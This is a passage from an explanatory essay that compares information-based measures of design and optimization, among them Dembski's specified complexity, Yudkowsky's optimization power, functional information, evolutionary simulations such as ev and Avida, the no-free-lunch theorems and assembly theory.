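The argument would have another gap even if the probabilities matched. A black box might turn apparent noise into an English message. An observer who does not know how the box works can describe the message easily but not the noise, so only the output is specified for that observer. Dembski's proof works only if the observer understands every step that led to the object, and for a living thing those steps may span billions of years.

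### The version based on Kolmogorov complexity

Dembski now says that his 2005 article "fell stillborn from the press", deservedly, because it was unclear. In 2013 Winston Ewert, working with Dembski and Robert Marks, published a cleaner version called algorithmic specified complexity. Dembski and Ewert adopted this approach in the second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023). The specified complexity of an event E is

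SC(E) = I(E) − K(E)

I(E) is −log₂ P(E), the event's improbability in bits. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest description that identifies the event. It extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Since there are roughly 2ᴷ descriptions of K bits or fewer, subtracting K has much the same effect as multiplying the probability by φ. The formula no longer includes the number of opportunities, so users must account for it when they decide how many bits are enough.

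Suppose ten people in a room were all born on 1 January. If birthdays are independent and spread evenly over the year, the probability of this is 1/365¹⁰, or about 85 bits of improbability. If the coincidence can be described in 40 bits, its specified complexity is 85 − 40 = 45 bits. Any particular set of ten unremarkable birthdays is just as improbable, but describing them means listing each one, which also takes about 85 bits, so their specified complexity is about zero.

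The new version comes with a theorem that, on the baseline, the probability of seeing any event with at least n bits of specified complexity is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The proof is short. If SC(E) is at least n, then I(E) is at least n + K(E), so the probability of E is at most 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ᴷ. The probability that any such event occurs is at most the sum of these limits. In a language where no description is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality guarantees that the terms 2⁻ᴷ add up to no more than 1, so the sum is at most 2⁻ⁿ. For the birthdays, the probability of any coincidence at least that striking is at most 1 in 35 trillion.

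No program can calculate K for every object, but this matters little. Any description someone finds is at least as long as the shortest one, so using its length in place of K never overestimates the specified complexity.

The mathematics is sound, and it answers the complaint that people can always find a pattern after the event. But someone still has to estimate P(E). Dembski and Ewert calculate −4 bits for random proteins that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and 215 bits for the evolution of the folded shape of beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from some antibiotics. Dembski grants that people can dispute these estimates. Even if 215 bits is right, it would fall well short of the roughly 400 that his 2005 formula required to allow for every opportunity in the universe. He also says that the challenge for intelligent design is always to find a biological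 system with a short description and a small probability of evolving "even by Darwinian means", and that probability is still missing for the flagellum.

### A test for non-randomness

For a string of n digits and a baseline of fair coin tosses, I is n. Specified complexity is then the string's length minus the length of its shortest description, which mathematicians already knew as its randomness deficiency. The logician Per Martin-Löf worked out a general theory of tests for randomness in 1966, and the deficiency can serve as such a test. A string with a high score does not look like the result of coin tosses.

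The philosopher Joseph Cosgrove argues in *Order, Organization, and Randomness* (2024) that the measure therefore detects order but not the organization found in living things. An orderly crystal has a short description, but a genome needs a long one, as a random sequence does, and attempts to compress DNA have had little success. Dembski agrees that the exact DNA sequence of *E. coli* is unlikely to have a short description. He would instead look for a short description that covers a range of sequences, such as all those that do a certain job, but this again requires knowing the probability that evolution would reach one of them.

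Cosgrove shows how easily a high score can mislead. In a 2014 paper, Ewert, Dembski and Marks encoded "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" at 32 bits per character, or 1,376 bits in total. Someone who knows that the text uses only letters and spaces can compress it to about 205 bits. The researchers treated the difference of 1,171 bits as detecting specified complexity in a meaningful sentence. Cosgrove points out that 43 random letters in the same format would score just as high, because the format fills most of the string with zeros. The test correctly ruled out that someone had produced the string by tossing a coin for each bit, but that result had nothing to do with the sentence's meaning.

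In the 2023 edition, the Gettysburg Address scores more than 7,000 bits because the two words of its title serve as a 40-bit description. Cosgrove objects that the title names the speech without compressing it, since a random sequence could be given a name too. The theorem holds only if the language is fixed independently of the event, and people coined this name because of the speech. If someone finds a second copy, the score is still good evidence that it derives from the first, but it can't show that the original had an author. The flagellum better meets the independence condition, because engineers had words for motors and propellers before biologists learned how it worked.

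If the language is independent and the baseline is stated, a high score is a good reason to reject that baseline, but it doesn't show what should replace it. Elsberry and Shallit suggest that if specified complexity detects anything, it detects the output of simple computational processes, which are common in nature.

Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars in 1967 shows how scientists deal with a signal that is plainly not random noise. She picked up radio pulses that arrived every 1.337 seconds. Her team considered an intelligent source and named the signal LGM-1, for "little green men". They then found similar signals from other parts of the sky. A natural source seemed much more likely than several widely separated civilizations sending the same kind of signal. Astronomers now attribute the pulses to spinning neutron stars.

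## Measuring optimization power in bits

Specified complexity depends partly on how briefly an observer can describe an outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, looked instead at how highly an agent would rank it. He wanted to make precise the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To calculate his measure, one ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. One then finds the probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome if no optimizer were at work, and converts it to bits:

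optimization power = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good, on the baseline)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst zero, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, gives this example. When the outcomes are not equally likely, it suggests that a natural baseline is what we would expect to happen if the agent did nothing.

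The choice of baseline can greatly change the score. Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room, and it succeeds. If the probability of finding the room tidy without the robot was 1/2048, the robot's optimization power is 11 bits, because 2048 is 2¹¹. If that probability was 1/2, the same work scores 1 bit.

The robot example comes from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where one reader worried that the measure makes optimization depend on ignorance. Someone who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by its success, so nothing would count as an optimizer. But the measure depends on how surprising the outcome would be without the robot. An observer who becomes more confident that the room would have stayed untidy should give the robot a higher score, however well they understand how it works. They can also estimate the baseline by experiment, setting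 up the same mess many times with and without the robot.

Choosing a baseline is harder when nobody has agreed on what it should leave out. Alex Altair, who studies the mathematics of optimization and agency, gives an example in *Introduction to Optimization* (2023). Space probes land on a planet hidden by fog, roll a long way and gather in clusters. The clusters score many bits if the baseline assumes that probes stay roughly where they land, but few if it accounts for the planet's craters. Similarly, a chess program that finds the best of 30 legal moves scores 4.9 bits against a baseline of random moves, but only 1 bit if the baseline is grandmasters who would find the move half the time.

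### What a high score is evidence for

Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. One reader replied that this repeats a familiar mistake, because the formula uses only the probability of such a good outcome without an optimizer. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of exactly 10 bits shows that none was at work, even though the baseline does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. Fitelson and colleagues made the same objection to Dembski's filter. A high score favours an optimizer only if an optimizer would have made the outcome more probable.

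The score doesn't measure difficulty either. If one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits, though both are equally easy to press. A process that makes a thousand random attempts and keeps the best will typically score about 10 bits without any skill.

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from effort and from what people find impressive. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only had to build it once, but the machine had to optimize each game separately. We therefore cannot tell from the number of bits in a good move whether a search took place during the game or during the design of the player. He expected that nobody could calculate exact values for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate, like Bayes' theorem.

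### Three similar formulas

Biologists use almost the same formula for a different purpose. The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003 to measure the complexity of molecules by what they do. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, applied it more widely. One chooses a function and finds the fraction F of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well as a given one:

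functional information = −log₂ F

Their simplest example is a ten-letter message reporting a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are 26¹⁰ (about 141 trillion) ten-letter strings. They guess that about 1,000 of these, such as FIREONMAIN, would quickly bring firefighters to roughly the right place. That gives about 37 bits, though they report 36.

This is optimization power with a function in place of a preference, usually with a baseline in which every configuration is equally likely. The table lists both alongside the later version of specified complexity, where K(E) is the length of the shortest description of the event.

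| Measure | Formula | What counts as a success | Deduction for a complicated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | −log₂ P(at least as good) | An outcome that ranks at least as high in the agent's preferences | None |
| Functional information | −log₂ F | A configuration that performs the function at least as well | None |
| Specified complexity | −log₂ P(E) − K(E) | An event with a short description | K(E) bits |

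The deduction can turn a positive score negative. Suppose we count concepts as Dembski did for the flagellum, and "message summoning firefighters to Main Street" contains four. There are about 10²⁰ descriptions of that length, so the deduction is 66 bits and the score is 37 − 66, or −29 bits. Ten letters are too few to rule out chance once we allow for the other things they might have meant. Hazen and colleagues don't need the deduction because they choose the function first and are not testing whether someone wrote the message.

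Dembski presents specified complexity as a legitimate measure of information whatever one thinks of intelligent design, but he mainly uses it to rule out chance and infer design. In *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014) wanted to quantify the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the same parts lying in a heap.

Defenders of functional information draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a high score. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes as a law of nature that functional information increases when many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. The paper applies this law to minerals and the formation of chemical elements in stars as well as to life. The law is nearly true by definition, since keeping the configurations that work better leaves fewer possible ones that work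 equally well. But it shows that a high score need not point to a designer.

F is hard to find. Calculating it requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs the function, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge is not feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when researchers have found one configuration that works, they generally cannot know how many others would work as well.

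### Preferences chosen after the event

An observer who chooses the preferences after seeing the outcome can give any outcome a perfect score. Suppose we toss a coin 20 times and rank the resulting sequence above all the others. The result is then the best of 1,048,576 possible outcomes, which is worth 20 bits. A rock that tumbles down a hillside also gets a perfect score if we rank the exact spot where it stops above every other. Dembski recognised a similar danger in his 2005 article, that a statistician who may rank outcomes by any rule can always find one that leads to rejecting chance.

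Yudkowsky had already suggested treating the presence of an optimizer as a hypothesis to be penalized for its complexity. An observer who doesn't know whether an optimizer is present must use some of the evidence to infer that it exists, some to infer its goal and some to infer how powerful it is. These assumptions are worth making only if they then predict enough of the remaining evidence to justify their complexity, and do better than simpler explanations. For example, if a coin always lands heads, assuming that it has the goal of landing heads adds complexity without improving the predictions.

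Altair develops the Bayesian side of this answer in *Detecting Optimization* (2023), using a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair. An always-heads coin produces this run with probability 1, and a fair coin produces it with probability 1/1,048,576. The odds that the coin always lands heads therefore rise from 1 to 999 to about 1,050 to 1. For a jumbled sequence, we could imagine a coin that always produces that sequence, but its prior probability is too small to matter, as it was for the hypothesis that Caputo had planned one exact sequence of draws.

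Altair applies the same reasoning to optimization. An optimizer could aim for an unremarkable state, but that is improbable in advance. If a system ends in a state that looks special, a mechanism that favours such states may be a better explanation than chance. Altair uses Kolmogorov complexity to define "special" without appealing to intuition. The rival hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and shorter programs get higher prior probabilities. The binary digits of pi look like coin tosses, but a short program can print them, so anyone who recognises them will quickly stop believing that a fair coin produced them.

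Suppose the shortest program that prints a sequence of n coin tosses is K bits long. If the program has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ and prints the sequence with certainty, its prior times its likelihood is about 2⁻ᴷ. A fair coin produces the sequence with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If we leave out the prior probability of a fair coin, the odds in favour of the program are therefore about 2ⁿ⁻ᴷ. The exponent, n − K, is the sequence's specified complexity under Dembski's formula.

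Both approaches need a simple pattern. Dembski eliminates the chance hypotheses and infers design, while Altair compares chance with rival explanations of how the pattern arose. The best explanation may then be a mindless mechanism, such as a coin with two heads. Chance can also remain the best explanation for a striking result if the rivals are improbable enough in advance.

Altair suggests that optimizing for any computable criterion lowers the Kolmogorov complexity of the final state, because we can describe that state by giving the criterion and then the state's position in a list of all the states that are at least as good. This would apply even when a simple goal has complicated results, as in chess, where "win" is a short criterion but the record of a won game may be long.

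For example, suppose a state takes 1,000 bits to write out, all states are equally likely under the baseline, and this state has an optimization power of 300 bits. Only 2⁷⁰⁰ states are at least as good, so 700 bits are enough to give its position in a list of them. If stating the criterion and cut-off takes another 100 bits, the full description takes 800 bits, 200 fewer than writing out the state. That difference is the optimization power minus the number of bits needed to state the criterion and cut-off.

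There may be no saving if the goal is complicated. Stating what natural selection favours might require describing an organism's whole environment, which is one reason to doubt that we should look for a short description in a genome. *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2019) argues that theorems about algorithmic specified complexity are irrelevant to whether evolution can accumulate information in the genome. Even when a short description exists, nobody may be able to find it. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program takes to run, and listing all the good states could take longer than the age of the universe.

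### Six requirements for a measure

Optimization power considers only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The researchers behind *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wanted a measure that also used utilities, which are numbers representing how much an agent values each outcome. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. In August 2023 they set out six requirements for scoring an action against a baseline:

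1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged too.
4. An action that gives the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each.

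The second and third are there because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always achieves the middle outcome, and another achieves the best half the time and the worst half the time. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 compared with 2, but it scores only log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, while the second averages half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

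The researchers proved that a measure meeting all six requirements must be expected utility on some scale. The sixth requirement makes an action's score an average of the scores for individual outcomes. The fifth makes these scores rank all gambles in the same order as the original utilities. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the scores and the utilities differ only in their unit and zero point, and the fourth requirement puts the zero at the baseline. One could, for example, divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The result is a sensible measure, but it adds little to what we could learn from expected utility itself.

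Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up the sixth requirement. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how much one probability distribution differs from another, to measure how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of what anyone wants. An action's score is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the action does. If the robot tidies the room and also repaints it, and nobody cares about the colour, the repainting doesn't raise its score. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

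Suppose the room is tidy half the time without the robot and three-quarters of the time with it. The score is

½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits

If the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to switch the robot on, the room will be tidy 62.5 percent of the time. The sixth requirement would make the score half of 0.21, or about 0.10 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives 0.05.

Without the sixth requirement, an action's score is no longer an average of scores for its possible outcomes. This is a disadvantage for an observer who has seen only one outcome. The judges in the Caputo case, for example, had one run of draws and would have needed to know the probabilities behind it to calculate a score.

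### Removing the agent from the baseline

Abram Demski, whose conversation with Filan led to the bottle-cap example, raises a more basic problem in *Meaning & Agency* (2023). He considers Yudkowsky's case of being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. We might measure the friend's optimization power against a baseline of random turns. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route arrives in time, random turns would succeed once in 59,049 attempts, which gives the friend about 16 bits.

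The passenger, however, believes that his friend is heading for the airport, so he expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. To construct a baseline of random turns, he must forget the friend's goal while keeping the rest of his picture of the world. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need a way to detect agents. We can therefore use the measure to check whether something we have already picked out behaves like an agent, but not to find the agent in the first place.

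The tidying experiment avoids this problem because it is obvious which object to remove from the room. It is much less clear what to remove from a trained network that may contain a search. Replacing all its weights with random ones would remove everything it had learned, so the score would include the effect of its heuristics as well as any search. To remove only the search, researchers would first have to find it. They cannot do this by removing one part at a time and checking whether performance suffers, because that test would wrongly class Filan's liver as an optimizer of his bank balance.

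### Systems that return to a target

*The Ground of Optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system in a way that does not require separating an agent from its surroundings. It is a whole physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. Yudkowsky measures how improbable the final result is, while Flint asks whether the system would still have reached its target from other starting points and after disturbances.

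A program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent passes this test. If someone overwrites its estimate while it is running, it still arrives at the right answer. A ball in a valley also passes, because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and a push changes only its route. Moving billiard balls fail, because shifting one changes where they come to rest. The test also rules out many of the targets that an observer might invent afterwards. For example, the tumbling rock would probably have stopped somewhere else if it had started a little to one side.

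The bottle cap does not make the bottle an optimizing system, because the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Water spilled outside does not go back in. Flint does regard a person trying to make money as part of an optimizing system that also includes the wider economy, but compares asking whether the person's liver is the part doing the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

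Suppose we add a robot to the valley whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. On an open slope, the ball reaches the bottom with or without help, so we learn nothing about the robot from the result. If a barrier blocks the slope, the ball will stop there without help, but a capable robot will lift it over. Flint counts the system with the robot as a stronger optimizing system because it can overcome more kinds of disturbance. Yudkowsky's measure can also reflect this difference if the baseline includes gravity. The robot then scores almost zero bits on the open slope and many bits with the barrier in place, because the ball is unlikely to reach the bottom unaided.

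The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways. Cutting a wire may disable it, and reversing a sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. The second change illustrates what Flint calls retargetability, which means that a tiny change can give the system a new target without making it less robust. A change that small generally won't make an ordinary ball roll somewhere else. Flint suggests that retargetability may bring us closer to the idea of an agent.

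*Defining Optimization*, a wiki page by a group that researches the foundations of agency, accepts that simple systems such as a rolling ball count as optimizing systems, but describes them as boring and reserves "agents" for the more interesting ones. This seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats passing Flint's test as evidence of a goal represented inside the system. A strong chess program wins from many different positions despite its opponent's efforts to stop it. The program, board and opponent together therefore behave like an optimizing system, whether the program searches ahead or relies on very good reflexes.

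## Simulated evolution and the difference between selection and design

An outcome that scores many bits against a baseline of blind chance may be almost certain once selection is at work. The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a short computer program. Its target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. On any one attempt, a monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar would type the line with a probability of

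1/27²⁸ ≈ 1/(1.2 × 10⁴⁰)

which is 133 bits of improbability. Dawkins's program also began with random characters, but it then copied the phrase many times with occasional errors, kept whichever copy was most like the target, and bred the next generation from that copy. In the run he printed, it reached the target in 43 generations.

The monkey has to get all 28 characters right at once, so their probabilities multiply. Selection can keep the correct characters while the others change. The effect is easiest to calculate in a simplified version that locks each correct character in place and redraws the others. The probability that a given character is still wrong after 100 draws is (26/27)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.023, so the probability that all 28 are right is about 0.977²⁸, or 52 percent, compared with about 8 in 10³⁹ for the monkey in 100 attempts. Dawkins's description includes no locking, so a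 copying error can spoil a correct character, but the spoiled copy usually loses to a better one.

Dawkins warned that the weasel program is misleading in one important way, because it judges every phrase by its resemblance to a distant target, whereas natural selection favours only what helps organisms survive and reproduce now. The program shows how much cumulative selection improves the odds of reaching a target, but not that selection can find something nobody specified in advance.

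### Programs without a target string

*Evolution of biological information* (Schneider, 2000) describes a program called ev that has no target string. It simulates the evolution of binding sites, the places on DNA where a protein attaches to control a gene. The protein recognises these sites by their sequence, so they must resemble one another enough to stand out from the rest of the DNA.

Each of ev's 64 organisms starts with 256 random DNA letters. One stretch of these letters encodes a recogniser, which adds up a score for each run of six letters and responds if the total is high enough. The program designates 16 positions as binding sites. An organism makes a mistake whenever its recogniser misses a site or responds somewhere else. Each generation, copies of the half with the fewest mistakes replace the other half, and each organism undergoes one random mutation.

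Picking out 16 positions from 256 takes log₂(256/16), or 4 bits per site. Schneider measured the information at the sites by how far their letters departed from a random mixture, and it started close to zero. After 704 generations an organism made no mistakes, and the information then stayed at around 4 bits per site. Across the 16 sites that is 64 bits, which random sequences would match about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts. When Schneider switched selection off, the information decayed back to zero, halving about every 61 generations, so selection was needed to maintain the pattern as well as to produce it.

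Nobody specified the sequences that evolved, though ev did fix the positions that the recogniser had to find. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* points out that ev also treats recognition as all or nothing, while real proteins bind to different sites with different strengths. This difference casts doubt on the prediction that real sites will settle at a particular number of bits, but not on the demonstration that selection can raise the number.

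Avida, a system for studying self-copying computer programs, specifies even less about the solution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program 50 instructions long. Fifteen of the instructions let the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions, and programs competed for space and for the energy they needed to run.

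A program earned extra energy if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "nand", and EQU requires at least five uses of it, coordinated with other instructions that move the strings. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. They gave larger rewards for harder functions, multiplying a program's energy supply by 2 for the easiest and by 32 for EQU.

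EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million versus 12.2 million). Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so blind search had no realistic chance of success. Rewarding the simpler functions made the difference because selection then preserved them, and later mutations could build on them. No single simpler function was essential, since EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations when Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for one or two of these functions at a time.

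In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The program was therefore irreducibly complex in Behe's sense. Yet 22 of those 35 instructions were also needed for simpler functions. A system that stops working when a part is removed may have evolved from one that lacked that part and did something else.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that their experiment confirmed this. This is a good answer to the claim that selection cannot, even in principle, build complex functions. It does not establish that a series of useful steps leads to any particular biological structure. Biologists have to investigate that case by case.

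### Active information

Dembski replied to such programs that the programmer smuggles the information in, mainly through the fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, turned this into a measure. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search succeeds with probability q, then

active information = log₂(q/p)

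Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. For someone who knows that every digit is even, there are only 3,125 possible combinations, so eight guesses have an 8 in 3,125 chance. This is 32 times higher, so the knowledge is worth 5 bits. False information has a negative value, since someone who wrongly believed that all the digits were odd would never open the lock.

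By this measure, the simplified weasel program has about 126 bits of active information over 100 attempts. Dembski and Marks used the version that locks correct letters in place and attributed the active information to knowledge of partial solutions. Their explanation is fair, because the program compares every attempt with the finished phrase.

They went on to conclude that it is inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creators of new information. Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A Vivisection of the ev Computer Organism*, applied the idea to Schneider's program. They reran it 10,000 times, and it succeeded 9,115 times within a limit of 100,000 evaluated organisms. They then listed five sources of active information:

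- The recogniser tends to respond at very few positions or at nearly all of them, which suits a task with few sites.
- The count of mistakes tells the search whether it is getting warmer or colder.
- The search makes many attempts.
- It discards harmful mutations and spreads helpful ones.
- The mutation rate is within a workable range.

The first is a real advantage built into the program. When the researchers gave each position in half the genome an even chance of being a site, the success rate fell to 5 percent. But the second, third and fourth are what happens when organisms reproduce, vary and compete, so calling them sources of information doesn't show that selection failed to produce the result.

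Montañez and colleagues also argued that ev's success was not due to its evolutionary algorithm, because a simpler method did better. They changed one letter at random, kept the change unless it increased the number of mistakes, and repeated. This took 10,601 attempts on average, while ev took 63,568. However, the simpler method also uses mutation and selection, with a population of one.

Schneider (2001) had already answered the charge of smuggling. Dembski had asked who or what counts the mistakes, and Schneider answered that in nature the environment does. A bacterium that cannot switch on the gene for digesting a certain sugar will starve if that sugar is the only food. A cliff formed by ordinary geological processes selects against animals that cannot see it. Dembski had also accused Schneider of fine-tuning a rule about tied scores. Schneider removed the rule, and the sites gained information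 as before.

Both sides can therefore agree that the information has a source, but they disagree about whether that source has to be intelligent. Active information cannot settle the disagreement, because it measures only how much better a process performs than blind search. Dembski still defends the principle of information conservation. Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of a podcast that promotes intelligent design, presents it as the claim that a search redistributes existing information. A biologist could accept that wording and say that selection transfers information from the environment into the genome.

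### The no-free-lunch theorems

Dembski supported the charge with a mathematical result about search algorithms. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on another. All algorithms, including blind search, perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, provided they never examine the same candidate twice.

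To see why, suppose three sealed boxes each contain a score of 0 or 1. There are eight ways to fill them, and the theorem gives all eight equal weight. If we open the first box and find a 1, four arrangements remain possible. The second box contains a 1 in two of them, and so does the third. The first score doesn't help us predict the others, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than any other. Häggström (2006), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, makes the same point with a shuffled deck of cards placed face down. No method of turning over the cards one by one will find the ace of spades sooner, on average, than any other.

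Dembski reasoned that natural selection is a search algorithm, so it can do no better than blind search unless someone has matched the fitness function to it. The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that this follows if every possible fitness function is equally likely. But that is a modelling assumption, and we can compare its consequences with what we observe.

Drawing a fitness function in this way is equivalent to drawing the fitness of each DNA sequence independently. Changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would then be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with random letters. Häggström estimates that a random sequence of that length would produce a complex organism with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. People are born with new mutations all the time, so if fitness worked like this, none of us would be alive. In reality, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness.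 This allows selection to work, because a slightly better variant is likely to have even better ones near it.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states exactly when the theorem applies. If every scoring function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set. In biology, the set would have to include a function that swaps the fitnesses of a mouse's genome and a string of gibberish. Very few sets meet this condition, and Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to.

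Dembski and Marks defend a uniform distribution by citing Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, the principle that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we know nothing about them. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Wolpert has also argued that the uniform distribution has a preferred status, and that anyone who wants a different one should justify it. The paper suggests that a more fundamental reply is to demand a reason for adopting any distribution at all. The dispute hardly matters for evolution, because we can learn what mutations do by observing them.

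Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems are useful for analysing problems that are not uniformly distributed, and he does not regard the uniform case as their main lesson. The theorems also apply to machine learning, where engineers usually choose the candidate algorithm that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one that does worst would work equally well. The usual practice therefore depends on an assumption about which problems people face, and Wolpert says nobody has stated that assumption formally.

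Defenders of design can still ask why nature has fitness functions that selection can climb. Dembski and Marks's *The Search for a Search* argues that a successful search must itself be found, and that finding one is no easier than solving the original problem blindly. But this again assigns probabilities to possible searches without evidence that nature chose among them according to those probabilities. Häggström attributes the similar fitness of similar genomes to the general tendency of like causes to have like effects. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009) adds that even if a designer arranged for smooth fitness functions, natural selection would work, and the designer would not be designing individual organisms. The argument for design would then be about the laws of nature rather than the flagellum.

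### Assembly theory

Lenski and colleagues knew that selection had produced EQU because they had recorded every ancestor. The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory to detect selection from the objects alone, without naming a designer or any other source of selection.

The basic quantity in assembly theory is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object when anything already built can be reused. ABRACADABRA has 11 letters, so adding one letter at a time takes ten steps. Building ABRA in three steps, adding C, A and D one at a time, and then attaching another ABRA takes seven. For molecules, the starting parts are chemical bonds.

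A complicated object might arise once by luck, so the theory also takes account of the number of copies. In 2023 Cronin, Walker and colleagues proposed the formula

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1)/N

where aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies of it, and N is the total number of objects. An object that occurs only once adds nothing to the total, however complicated it is. The reasoning is that each joining step could have gone many other ways, so undirected chemistry should seldom make many copies of one molecule that takes many steps.

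Two years earlier, the group had tested the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments. Molecules with a higher index tended to produce more kinds of fragments, so the researchers could estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. They compared samples from living things with non-living ones, including material from a meteorite. Only the biological samples contained molecules with an index above about 15, and the group proposed that value as a threshold for detecting life.

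In 2024, the mineralogist Robert Hazen, who had helped to develop functional information, and his colleagues challenged the threshold of 15. They calculated indices as high as 21 for molecule-like clusters in rare minerals that form without life. Walker, Cronin and colleagues replied that the threshold applies to measured indices, and that Hazen's group had only calculated theirs. This is a reasonable defence of the instrument, but it gives no reason to expect that non-living chemistry can never exceed 15. The index counts the steps on the shortest possible route to a molecule. The molecule's probability depends on the routes that real chemistry takes, and some of these may be easy despite having many steps.

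Hector Zenil, who studies algorithmic complexity, and his colleagues argue that the assembly index is a version of Lempel–Ziv file compression, which also reuses repeated parts. They also argue that existing measures of complexity separate living from non-living samples at least as well as the index does. Cronin, Walker and colleagues answered in 2025 with examples in which the index and standard compression methods give different results. These examples don't refute Zenil's second argument, because two measures can differ mathematically and still detect life equally well.

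Assembly theory's conclusion is weaker than Dembski's, and the theory's proponents set its threshold using measured samples, so a single well-documented mineral above the threshold could refute it. Even if the threshold holds, it cannot distinguish selection from design, because a drug that a chemist designed and a factory made in bulk would pass it as easily as a molecule from a plant.

### Selection, foresight and trained models

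A designer can choose a part for what it will make possible later, whereas selection favors only what works now. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, one mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it. An engineer who knew what was coming might have accepted the loss on purpose. Selection doesn't act on future benefits, so the line survived by luck, and only two programs ever had the harmful combination.

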